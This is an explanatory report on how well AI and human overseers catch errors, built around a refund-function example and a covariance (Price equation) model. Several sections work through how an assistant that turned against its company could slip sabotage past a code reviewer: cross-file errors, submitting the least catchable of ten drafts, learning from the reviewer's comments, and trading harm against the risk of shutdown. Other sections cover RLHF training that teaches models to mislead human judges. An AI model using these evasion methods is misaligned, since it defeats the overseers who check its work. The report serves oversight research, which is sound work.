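# Honest mistakes and errors chosen to escape an overseer

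## What a catch rate measures, and why the source of the errors matters

In AI safety research, an overseer is the person, model or team of both that judges whether an AI system's output is acceptable. The overseer's catch rate is the share of erroneous outputs, or of known errors, that it flags, and its miss rate is the remainder. Developers use these rates to decide how much AI-written work to accept without closer review. The rates usually come from mistakes that a system made while trying to do well, or from errors that experimenters inserted for a test. A system trying to get errors past the overseer would have reason to make different ones, and an overseer with a good catch rate on the usual errors may catch fewer of these.

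Suppose a company has an AI assistant that writes code and a second AI model that reviews each change before it goes live. Over a year, the reviewer flags most of the assistant's mistakes, such as wrong date formats and missing checks. The manager concludes that the reviewer would catch sabotage too. That follows only if harmful code the assistant wrote on purpose would be about as easy for the reviewer to notice as the mistakes were. The year's record is no evidence of that if nobody was trying to get anything past the reviewer. The manager also has to assume that the known mistakes are representative of all of them, even though bugs that everyone missed aren't in the record.

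### Catch rates and false alarms

Current AI reviewers can fall well short of this imaginary one. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models review the same 90 patches, or proposed code changes, to the web framework Django. AI agents had written the patches, all of which passed a standard benchmark's tests. Stricter tests, followed by a recheck of each label, split them into 55 wrong and 35 correct. Opus 5.5, the largest model, caught 55% of the wrong patches at high effort, a setting that has the model do more work before it answers. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, caught 22% at low effort. Nobody had built the wrong patches to deceive. Some of the misses are open to dispute, since for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the stricter test may require something that was not in the original request.

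A catch rate means little on its own, because a reviewer could reach 100% by rejecting everything. It has to be compared with the false alarm rate, which is how often reviewers flag work that contains no error. Over all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers rejected the patch in 205 of 495 reviews of wrong patches (about 41%) and 27 of 315 reviews of correct ones (about 9%). The gap between the two rates shows that the reviewers could tell wrong patches from correct ones.

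Judging a reviewer only by how useful its comments are misleads in the other direction, because a reviewer can make mostly useful comments and still miss most defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI review systems on 174 sets of code changes from real projects, each of which had introduced one known defect. The best system found about a third of the defects. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%, although the AI judges in the study rated 78% of its comments useful.

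Developers deliberately choose a point on this trade-off. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tuned its code reviewer to catch somewhat fewer bugs and raise fewer false alarms, because programmers bypass a noisy tool. In this account, a comment is worth making if the expected benefit of catching a real bug exceeds the effort of checking the comment plus the expected harm from a false alarm. OpenAI prefers over-sensitive automated checks when it uses them to train its code-writing models. The same underlying model can therefore have quite different catch rates depending on what its owner wants from it, and a reviewer tuned to avoid false alarms lets some doubtful code through by design.

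The sample matters as much as the tuning. Sashiko, an AI reviewer of patches to the Linux kernel, found 53.6% of the bugs in a test set that its developers drew from 1,000 recent kernel changes. Human reviewers had let every one of those bugs through, which makes their catch rate on the same set zero. That is hardly a fair verdict on the humans, who presumably stopped plenty of other bugs before they reached the kernel. The set consists of what was left over after they had looked. (The developers put Sashiko's false alarms within about 20%, from a limited manual check, and call that figure the harder one to measure.)

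A catch rate depends on both the overseer and the set of errors, so it can change when only the source of the errors changes. OpenAI's team tested its reviewer on issues that people had already confirmed, some in code written by humans and some in code written by Codex, the company's coding model. The reviewer found more of the issues in the human code, and its performance fell faster on the Codex code as the team reduced its computing power. Such a difference can arise even if neither the humans nor Codex intended any harm.

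### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

The manager could hire an expert to audit the reviewer, but that fails once the system under review knows more than anyone available to check it. Scalable oversight is the study of how weaker judges, human or AI, can supervise stronger systems and keep doing so as the systems improve. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, say it must cope both with models that know things their overseers do not and with models that mislead on purpose. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, likewise write that most methods in the field ultimately aim to help a judge find errors in arguments from possibly deceptive models. They add that experiments have mostly scored whether the judge's verdict was right, with far less attention to whether the judge found the actual flaw. A judge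 who rejects a bad argument for a bad reason still adds to the catch rate, but there is less reason to expect that judge to catch the next one.

Methods of scalable oversight are hard to test because they can't be scored on tasks where nobody can tell whether the answers are right. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, called sandwiching. Experimenters pick a task on which a model already knows more than lay participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, as everyone would have to with a more capable model. The experts then score the result.

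Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, using existing answer keys in place of the experts. Participants chatted with an AI assistant and then answered multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge, they scored 57% unaided and 75% with the assistant, while the assistant alone scored 66% at best. On QuALITY, which asks about stories of about 5,000 words, participants had five minutes to answer, and the corresponding scores were 49%, 77% and 67%. These scores measure accuracy rather than catch rate, but both depend on the same skill, since a person can beat the assistant only by overruling it when it is wrong.

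The participants managed this partly because of how the assistant behaved. Some asked it about each answer choice in a separate true-or-false question, reset the conversation between questions, and looked for contradictions. Others asked for a quotation from the story and looked it up. They learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic. When a participant corrected it, the assistant conceded, sometimes too readily. Its developers had trained it to be helpful, and its errors were honest mistakes, meaning that it made them while trying to give a correct answer. An assistant determined to give a wrong answer could have repeated it after every reset, and chosen a topic where participants had nothing to look up.

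Other errors come from a model better described as "indifferent" than "helpful". Bowman and colleagues borrow Cotra's example of asking GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for medical advice. The model had absorbed a great deal of both medical research and uninformed writing about medicine, and without the right prompting it might reproduce either. Its bad advice wouldn't be an attempt at a correct answer, but it wouldn't be aimed at anyone's weak points either, so it belongs with the honest mistakes when measuring a catch rate.

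Later work has made the encouraging result look weaker even on its own terms. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on the MMLU questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Part of the gain could have come from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they did not. In their own study, the team gave 192 participants hard questions, of which a version of GPT-4 got 75% right, and told them that the model was usually but not always correct. Showing people the model's arguments for both answers brought no overall advantage, though it did improve accuracy where the model was wrong. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

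This kind of deference does little harm when a model's errors are few and unintended. Someone who always defers to a model that is right on 75% of questions will also be right on 75% of them. But if the model can choose which questions it gets wrong, it can also choose which ones that person gets wrong.

Some experiments don't rely on a cooperative model. In debate, two copies of a model argue opposite sides before a judge, so even a helpful model has to make the best case it can for a wrong answer. Bowman and colleagues see this as a reason for testing debate by sandwiching. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, went further and instructed models to defeat their overseer, for instance by hiding a backdoor in a program. But an ordinary sandwiching experiment, like an ordinary code-review benchmark, measures how well an overseer catches honest mistakes.

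### Three sources of error

The manager's assistant might write the following function for an online shop. The shop lets customers claim a refund up to and including the thirtieth day, for no more than they paid.

```
def refund(order, amount, today):
    if (today - order.date).days >= 30:
        return "too late"
    if amount > price_paid(order):
        return "too much"
    try:
        payments.send(order.customer, amount)
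    except Exception:
        pass
    return "refunded"
```

It contains three errors. The first condition turns away customers on day thirty because the assistant made a common, honest mistake and wrote "30 or more" instead of "more than 30".

The last five lines send the money and, if the payment fails, ignore the failure and report a refund anyway. Suppose the assistant's training rewarded code for passing tests, and few of the tests checked what happens when a payment fails. Code that hid a failure then scored as well as code that reported it, and sometimes better, since a crash fails a test. After enough training, the assistant habitually writes code that hides failures. We can call this an error selected by training, because it became common when training didn't penalise it, without the assistant intending to mislead anyone.

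The remaining error is in the line that compares the amount with `price_paid(order)`. That helper function is in another file and, despite its name, returns the list price before discounts, so a customer who bought at half price can now claim a refund of twice what they paid. Suppose the assistant knows this, and also knows that the reviewer reads only the changed lines. The error is then adversarially placed, meaning that the assistant chose it because it expected the overseer to miss it. This blind spot is realistic, since according to OpenAI, most earlier attempts at automated review showed the model the changed lines and little else.

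An assistant that had trusted the helper's name would have written the same line. The source of an error therefore may not be visible in the error itself, and this reviewer would miss the line in either case. But a saboteur would produce such lines more often, because it looks for misleading helpers, while an honest author only comes across one now and then.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind draw a similar distinction. They separate mistakes, where an AI system does not know that its output will cause harm, from misalignment, where it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on mistakes as it does on human error. For misalignment, they borrow from computer security and treat the AI as an adversary, specifically an untrusted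 insider. Their notion of knowing includes a bias that training has made instinctive, so some errors selected by training would count as misalignment. For catch rates, it is more useful to treat these errors separately, because they can concentrate in an overseer's blind spots without anyone intending it.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes that case for AI systems that do safety research. It argues that training on human approval leaves a system's mistakes concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the system has no hidden aim. It treats deliberate sabotage as a separate way for such research to fail. The paper argues from how training works and does not measure the size of the effect.

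The claim to test is that a manager may learn little about adversarially placed errors from a catch rate measured on honest mistakes. How much the two rates can differ depends on how unevenly the overseer catches different kinds of error. For the assistant's own choices to cause a difference, it needs a motive to mislead and some knowledge of the overseer. A helpful model that knew the overseer's blind spots would, if anything, take more care there. A saboteur that doesn't know how the overseer works has to guess where to put its errors, and crude sabotage may well be easier to spot than an ordinary slip. A single fact can be enough knowledge. In the refund example, it was that the reviewer did not open other files.

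Some systems could have much more than that. OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks, and Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for signs of the model learning to game or avoid its own checks. They have no clean way to measure this directly, so they compare how often the reviewer raises issues worth acting on in code by Codex and in code by humans. Code authors made changes after 46% of the comments on Codex's work and 53% of those on human work, which the team interprets as a sign that the reviewer remains about as effective on both. The comparison counts only issues the reviewer raised, so an error placed where the reviewer would miss it would not change either percentage.

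## How one checker can have very different catch rates

Suppose the manager sorts a year of the assistant's honest mistakes into kinds, each made up of errors that the reviewer catches at roughly the same rate. The figures below are invented and assume that the manager somehow knows about every mistake, including the ones the reviewer missed.

| Kind of error | Share of honest mistakes | Catch rate |
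|---|---|---|
| Wrong condition, such as "30 or more" for "more than 30" | 50% | 95% |
| Missing check on an input | 30% | 85% |
| Timing error, which appears when two requests arrive at once | 15% | 60% |
| Cross-file error, a wrong assumption about code in another file | 5% | 10% |

The catch rate on honest mistakes as a whole is the average of the four rates, with each one counted according to its share:

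```
0.50 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.825
```

So the reviewer catches 82.5% of honest mistakes. Suppose the assistant turns against the company, knows these figures, and makes only cross-file errors. The catch rate falls to 10% because the mix of errors has changed, even though the reviewer works just as hard and the manager measured the 82.5% correctly.

### The covariance formula

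To compare any two sources of error, let pᵢ be the share of kind i among honest mistakes, qᵢ its share among errors from the other source, and cᵢ its catch rate. The honest catch rate is Σ pᵢcᵢ, where Σ means adding up over all the kinds, and the other source's catch rate is Σ qᵢcᵢ. The ratio qᵢ/pᵢ is how many times more common the kind is in the other source. If E stands for an average weighted by the honest shares, then

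```
Σ qᵢcᵢ = Σ pᵢ (qᵢ/pᵢ) cᵢ = E[(q/p) × c]
       = E[q/p] × E[c] + Cov(q/p, c) = Σ pᵢcᵢ + Cov(q/p, c)
```

The second line uses the definition of covariance, the average of a product minus the product of the averages. The average of the ratio is 1 because Σ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ) = Σ qᵢ, and shares add up to 1.

The other source's catch rate is the honest rate plus the covariance between the change in the error mix and the reviewer's catch rate for each kind of error. If the change is unrelated to what the reviewer can catch, the covariance is zero and the catch rate stays the same. An author with different habits can therefore face the same 82.5%. If the mix shifts towards errors the reviewer tends to miss, the covariance is negative and the rate falls. For the assistant that makes only cross-file errors, the ratio of its share to the honest share is 20 for that kind and 0 for the others. The average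 of ratio times catch rate is 0.05 × 20 × 0.10, or 0.10, so the covariance is 0.10 − 0.825 = −0.725.

The formula has no term for intention, so anything that moves errors towards the checker's weak spots lowers the catch rate. Training can do this by selecting for errors the checker misses.

Evolutionary biologists call the same identity the Price equation and use it to describe natural selection. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) derives it for any two sets whose members can be matched up. The change that selection causes in the average of a trait equals the covariance of the trait with fitness, divided by average fitness. Here the trait is the catch rate, and the ratio q/p corresponds to fitness. Critics have dismissed the equation as a tautology. Frank accepts that it is true by definition, but values it for separating the effect of selection from everything else.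 The criticism is relevant here too, since the formula can't predict which errors an adversary would make. That depends on the q's, which someone has to find out or assume.

The full Price equation has a second term for changes in the trait itself, which here is the catch rate for each kind of error. An adversary could keep the honest mix of errors but disguise them better. Suppose a misleading comment above each wrong condition cut the catch rate on that kind from 95% to 75%. Wrong conditions make up half the errors, so the overall rate would fall by 10 points, to 72.5%. One can account for this by adding the second term or by treating disguised wrong conditions as a separate kind. The rest of the example does the latter, so each kind's catch rate stays the same whoever made the error.

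In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) used a closely related model for systems that watch a network for intruders. Such a system has some probability of missing each attack, and its overall miss rate is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often each attack occurs. They recommended measuring detection separately for each category of attack, because attackers control how often each one occurs. Their covariance formula compares two detectors rather than two sources of attack, but it uses the same averages.

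### How uneven real overseers are

The overall catch rate is an average of the rates for each kind of error, so no source of errors can push it below the rate for the kind the overseer catches least often. If the reviewer caught 82.5% of every kind, the overall rate would be 82.5% for any mix of errors. The model therefore predicts a large drop only for an overseer whose catch rates differ a lot between kinds.

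An AI reviewer can catch most errors of one kind and none of another. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers and had two older open-weight models review them. Working from the text alone, Pixtral-Large caught 67% of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08. It caught 36% of the numbers that contradicted a figure elsewhere in the paper and none of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy fell with a model's depth when the tables showed it rising. Qwen2.5-VL caught 28% of the invalid statistical claims and only 1% of the contradictory numbers. Someone who knew only Pixtral-Large's catch rates would therefore have underestimated how often contradictory numbers get past Qwen2.5-VL.

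Other systems show smaller gaps. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a commercial paper reviewer called Reviewer3 found 35.4% of planted errors in experiments but 10.0% of those in reasoning. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well language models spot bad citations. GPT-5.1 did worst on real papers with the authors swapped (44.8%) and on slightly wrong titles (57.7%), both of which require exact recall of the reference. The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) had more even rates. It caught 60.0% of 90 planted errors overall, and its rates across four categories ranged from 53.8% for cross-references to 66.7% for formulas. Someone who knew only those four rates could have lowered the catch rate by only about six points, by making only cross-reference errors.

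The lowest published figure in the table may be higher or lower than the overseer's true catch rate on its weakest kind of error. It may be much too high because the categories follow subject matter, and each probably mixes errors that are easy and hard for the overseer to catch. Littlewood and Strigini suggest splitting categories until the chance of detection is nearly constant within each, for example by counting the same attack under heavy and light network traffic as two types. But finer categories contain fewer errors each, and the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be below the true lowest rate. The *HALLMARK* test had between 26 and 76 citations of each type. With so few, two tools have to differ by 22 to 39 percentage points on a type for the difference to be reliably detectable.

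### Keeping the least catchable of ten mistakes

An adversary can choose from the same errors that honest authors make. For example, the assistant could draft ten faulty versions of a change, each with one ordinary mistake drawn in the usual proportions, and submit the one whose mistake the reviewer is least likely to catch. It might rank them by running its own copy of the reviewer, which is easy to imagine when the same underlying model both writes and reviews changes, as at OpenAI.

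The chance that none of the ten is a cross-file error is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. So about 40% of the time the assistant has at least one cross-file error and submits that. It submits a timing error if it has one of those and no cross-file error, which happens with probability 0.95¹⁰ − 0.80¹⁰, or about 49%. The same reasoning gives 0.80¹⁰ − 0.50¹⁰, or about 11%, for a missing check, and 0.1% for a wrong condition. The catch rate is then

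```
0.401 × 0.10 + 0.491 × 0.60 + 0.106 × 0.85 + 0.001 × 0.95 ≈ 0.43
```

The catch rate has roughly halved, although every submitted error is one the assistant might have made honestly. The rate would be 74% with two drafts to choose from, 57% with five, and 14% with fifty. The first few drafts lower it most, and it never falls below 10%, however many drafts there are. These figures hold only if the assistant ranks its drafts perfectly. With a noisier ranking, the rate would fall more slowly.

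This sort of selection can leave a trace. Wrong conditions make up about 58% of the errors the reviewer catches when the assistant errs honestly, but only about 0.2% when it always submits the least catchable of ten errors, in which case timing errors make up 69%. A manager who sorted the caught errors by kind would notice the change, even without knowing what the reviewer had missed. But if the assistant selects errors only occasionally, such as one for every hundred honest errors, the record of caught errors will look much the same as before.

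### Errors that survive repeated checking

The mix of errors can also shift without anyone choosing it. Suppose the company runs the reviewer over its code repeatedly, and programmers fix whatever it catches. Each round leaves a fraction 1 − cᵢ of the errors of kind i, so after k rounds the number left of each kind is proportional to pᵢ(1 − cᵢ)ᵏ. The next table follows an initial stock of honest mistakes through five rounds, assuming that the reviewer has a fresh, independent chance of catching each remaining error in every round.

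| Rounds completed | Errors remaining | Cross-file errors among them | Catch rate on those remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% | 82.5% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 26% | 58.6% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 56% | 35.0% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 77% | 21.9% |
| 4 | 3.7% | 89% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 95% | 12.5% |

Five rounds remove almost 97% of the mistakes. But the reviewer catches only about 12.5% of those that remain, which makes them nearly as hard for it to catch as errors chosen by an adversary who knows all four catch rates. The bugs in Sashiko's test set are also errors that remained after review, since all of them had got past human reviewers of the Linux kernel.

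The Price equation gives the fall in the catch rate in the first round. If an error's fitness is its chance of surviving, 1 − c, then the covariance of fitness with c is minus the variance of c, and the average fitness is one minus the honest catch rate. The catch rate therefore falls by Var(c)/(1 − E[c]). In the example, that is 0.0419/0.175, or 23.9 points, which takes the catch rate from 82.5% to 58.6%. If the overseer is equally likely to catch every error, the variance is zero and the surviving errors are no harder for it to catch than the original ones.

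A second review by the same reviewer also adds less than the overall catch rate suggests, because errors that escape one review are more likely than average to escape the other. If the two reviews were independent, each with a miss rate of 17.5%, about 3.1% of honest mistakes would escape both, but the table shows 7.3%. The difference is again the variance of the catch rate. This is a special case of Littlewood and Strigini's formula for two detectors.

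Even this assumes that the reviews are independent for any given error. At the opposite extreme, a reviewer that always gives the same verdict on the same code would never catch an error it had missed the first time, however often the company ran it. Real models are somewhere in between. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had several models review them repeatedly. When the same model reviewed the material in two separate sessions, both sessions found 52.2% of the errors that at least one of them found. When the sessions used different models, this overlap was 37 to 46%. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. Song could not separate the benefit of a different model from that of a better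 one, and the records of the same-model reviews lack the raw output, so these figures are best taken as rough.

A well-meaning assistant can also produce errors that survive review if it rewrites its code until the reviewer accepts it. Suppose half its drafts contain an error and the reviewer never rejects a correct one. Of every 100 drafts, 50 correct ones and about 9 wrong ones pass, so about 15% of accepted drafts are wrong. More attempts will not reduce that percentage, because the odds are the same for each new draft. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make this argument about programs that a model regenerates until they pass a set of tests. If the tests sometimes pass a wrong program, accuracy has a limit that more computing power cannot raise. On two standard sets of programming problems with limited tests, they also found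 that weaker models had more wrong programs pass. In the reviewer example, the wrong drafts that pass have the mix of errors in the table's row for one round, so an independent second look would catch only 58.6% of them.

### Why honest mistakes do not reveal the weakest kind

A table made from honest mistakes will leave out rare kinds of error, so the manager can't safely rely on the lowest catch rate in the table instead of the average.

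The reviewer might also never catch a further kind of mistake that makes up 0.1% of honest mistakes. A random sample of 200 mistakes has about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of containing none of that kind. Medical statisticians have a rule for this situation, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. If something did not happen in n cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. So a blind spot that never shows up in a sample of 200 could still make up about 1.5% of honest mistakes, fifteen times the share in the example.

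The manager would need about 3,000 mistakes to have a 95% chance of seeing this kind even once. One instance would hardly be enough to estimate its catch rate, and thirty would take about 30,000 mistakes. Catch rates for more common kinds are also hard to estimate. A sample of 200 mistakes should contain about ten cross-file errors. If the reviewer caught one of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

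The average catch rate doesn't reveal the new kind of error either. Adding it lowers the honest catch rate from 82.5% to 82.4%, while chance alone typically moves an estimate based on 200 mistakes by 2.7 points. But if an adversary knows about the new kind, the catch rate for the adversary's errors falls from 10% to zero. Honest authors make this error so rarely that the manager has little reason to care about it until someone makes it on purpose.

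The share can even be zero. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* describes a large British bank whose cash machines checked a customer's PIN against an encrypted copy on the card's magnetic strip. Nothing tied that copy to the account number, so a criminal with a card-writing machine could put someone else's account number on his own card and withdraw money with his own PIN. Customers who forget or mistype their PINs never produce a card like that, so a log of their mistakes, however long, would not have included one. The ratio qᵢ/pᵢ is then undefined, and the covariance formula no longer applies. The weighted average still does, but it needs a catch rate that can't be estimated from honest mistakes.

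Anderson and Needham contrast Murphy's computer, on which things go wrong by chance, with Satan's, which gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. They also show how long a weakness can go unnoticed, using examples of short sequences of messages that computers exchange to prove their identity to each other. Researchers took twelve years to find a serious flaw in one sequence and seventeen years to find one in another, even though each was only a few lines long and experts had studied both.

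Better statistics can help with part of this. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each of a set of test queries was to make a model misbehave. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, so the team could forecast failures at up to a thousand times the volume they had tested. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists several newer methods for estimating outcomes too rare for direct testing, including some that work with a given distribution of inputs. These methods suit a developer who expects much more of the same traffic. An adversary who picks the inputs changes the distribution, so a forecast for honest traffic doesn't show how often a blind spot will come up once someone is aiming for it.

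Experimenters can make up for the shortage of rare errors by planting them, but only the kinds they think to include. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), AI overseers kept catching planted errors even when the work came with a long, self-congratulatory account of it, and they named the requirement the work had broken in 98.1% of correct rejections. But the evidence against the work was always on the screen, so the paper measured the catch rate for visible errors. It treats concealed errors as a separate question and doesn't measure their catch rate.

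### How much the adversary has to know

In the example, the catch rate falls to 10% only in the worst case, when the adversary knows the catch rate for each kind of error and is free to act on that knowledge. An adversary that doesn't know these rates has no reason to prefer one kind of error over another. If it keeps the same mix as honest mistakes, the checker still catches 82.5% of its errors.

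That holds only if the adversary is quite ignorant, though. It can follow the rule "avoid the usual mistakes" without knowing anything about the reviewer, and the rule works well here. An adversary that picked one of the four kinds at random, with equal chances, would be caught 62.5% of the time, because the rare kinds are also the ones the reviewer catches least. The figures are invented, but this pattern is plausible, since developers are likely to tune a reviewer on the mistakes they see most often. The rule would backfire if the rare kinds were easier to catch, as crude sabotage might be.

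An adversary that only partly knows the checker's weak spots can still lower the catch rate. If half its errors are of the kind the checker catches least often and the rest are honest mistakes, the checker catches 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 82.5%, or about 46%, of them. The rate is similar when an adversary picks the least catchable of ten drafts, which only requires a way to compare errors and no list of weak spots.

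Adversaries can also learn. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, point out that an attacker starts with an incomplete view of the system and gains something even from failure, since each wrong guess at a password leaves fewer to try. They expect attackers to drop methods that stop working and invent new ones, so security has no equivalent of the fixed pattern of use that engineers assume when they measure reliability. Similarly, an assistant that sees and remembers the reviewer's comments would learn over time, from its own honest mistakes, which errors draw a comment. The q's in the formula would then shift towards errors the reviewer tends to miss, and a catch rate that was accurate last year could be too high this year.

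Auditors make a similar distinction without putting numbers on it. IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), an international auditing standard, states that auditors are more likely to miss a serious misstatement caused by fraud than one caused by error, and that procedures which work for error may not work for fraud. It also states that fraud by managers is harder to detect than fraud by other employees, because managers can often alter records or override controls. In the model, an employee can shift the mix of errors, while a manager may be able to lower the catch rates.

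The adversary's aims can raise the catch rate. If the assistant wants to bring down the shop's website, and only a wrong condition or a missing check would do that, its best choice is a missing check, which the reviewer catches 85% of the time. The covariance is then positive, and the manager's figure of 82.5% is slightly too low.

More often, an adversary would have to weigh damage against the risk of discovery. Littlewood and colleagues argue that a security model should include the attacker's rewards, which can be negative when the attack is detected. Suppose a missing check is worth 10 units to the assistant if it gets through, and a cross-file error is worth 1. If getting caught carries no penalty, the assistant prefers the missing check, because a 15% chance of 10 units is worth more than a 90% chance of 1. The reviewer then catches 85% of the assistant's errors, and the company loses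 1.5 units per attempt on average, if its loss equals the assistant's gain.

Now suppose the company shuts the assistant down when it catches an error it believes was deliberate, which lowers the assistant's payoff by 1 unit. The missing check is then worth 1.5 − 0.85 = 0.65 to the assistant and the cross-file error is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the assistant switches to cross-file errors. The reviewer's catch rate on deliberate errors falls from 85% to 10%, but the company's expected loss per attempt also falls, from 1.5 units to 0.9.

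## Training against a checker favours the errors it misses

A company can also use an automated reviewer's verdicts to train the assistant. Training then penalises only the errors the reviewer catches, so the ones it misses, like the hidden payment failures in the refund example, make up a growing share of those that remain. This can happen even if the assistant knows nothing about the reviewer.

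### How ratings turn into habits

The best-known training of this sort is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of a language model's outputs, often by picking the better of two. Human ratings are too slow and expensive to use throughout training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. Then, over many rounds, the language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

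If a rater notices the error in a wrong answer, they rate the answer low, and the reward model learns to give similar answers low scores. If the rater misses the error, the reward model learns to reward whatever made the answer convincing.

The reward model also makes mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, consider these less harmful as long as people can recognise the bad outputs. For example, a model trained to maximise an automatic score for summaries may write barely readable ones, but anyone who reads them will see the problem. The mistakes are more harmful if the tricks that raise the reward model's score also fool people.

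Developers usually penalise the language model for drifting too far from its starting point. If π₀ gives the original probability of each output, π the new probability and r the reward, then training tries to maximise

```
E[r] − β × KL(π‖π₀)
```

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Let π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective then equals β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*). The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective. Ideal training therefore multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales.

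In the invented example with four kinds of error, suppose that half of the assistant's changes are wrong at first and that the reviewer never flags correct code. A change gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if the reviewer flags it, so a kind of error with catch rate c gets an average reward of 1 − c. The table shows the result for different values of 1/β, where a higher value means stronger training.

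| 1/β | Changes that are wrong | Cross-file errors among them | Catch rate | Undetected errors, as a share of all changes | The same share if every possible change is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 5% | 82.5% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
| 1 | 31% | 10% | 77.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| 3 | 10% | 32% | 57.8% | 4.3% | 42.2% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 98% | 11.4% | 1.6% | 88.6% |

Undetected errors fall from 8.8% of all changes to 1.6%, so training helps here even though the catch rate drops sharply. A falling catch rate therefore doesn't by itself mean that training has done harm.

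The last column covers tasks for which the assistant can't write a correct version. On these tasks, training can only replace errors the reviewer catches with errors it misses, and the share of undetected errors rises fivefold. In this model, whether training against a checker does good or harm depends largely on whether the assistant can get the work right.

The calculation also assumes that nothing scores higher than correct work. A real reward model may give a higher score to a confident wrong answer than to a hesitant right one. Training can then keep raising the score while the outputs get worse, which is called reward model over-optimisation. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

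### Human judges before and after training

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 answered questions about long passages from QuALITY. It chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote Python programs to solve programming puzzles from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of a puzzle's tests, an average of 34.

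The team hired 35 people to judge the answers. They could read the passage and had 3 minutes for each judgement. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had 10 minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Each group judged outputs for 250 questions from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them.

For QuALITY, the team tried a task-specific reward model, trained on human judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions, and a general one, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers. The team had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the coding task. Judges in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in APPS. This rule's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost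 as high as the correlation of 0.63 between human judges.

Human approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the setting, while correctness barely changed. The next table shows how often judges approved wrong outputs, which the paper calls the false positive rate and this report calls the miss rate.

| Task and reward | Miss rate before RLHF | Miss rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
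| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges' catch rate therefore fell from 59.0% to 34.9% in the first setting and from 70.4% to 52.1% on the programs. These figures count an unsure judge as having caught the error.

The comparison uses only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Otherwise, the catch rate might have fallen just because training had fixed the easily noticed errors. The restriction is even more informative on QuALITY, where each question had only one wrong answer, so both versions must have chosen the same one. Only the argument for that answer had changed, which means training had lowered the catch rate by disguising the same error better.

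Training could also change the kinds of errors in the model's programs. After training, the model made fewer of the mistakes that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Its wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied more on running tests. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the APPS tests, but its clear structure let a judge spot a missing condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6% of the APPS tests but all three tests that the judge wrote.

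The judges don't seem to have been careless with the trained model's work. They spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people can't account for the result.

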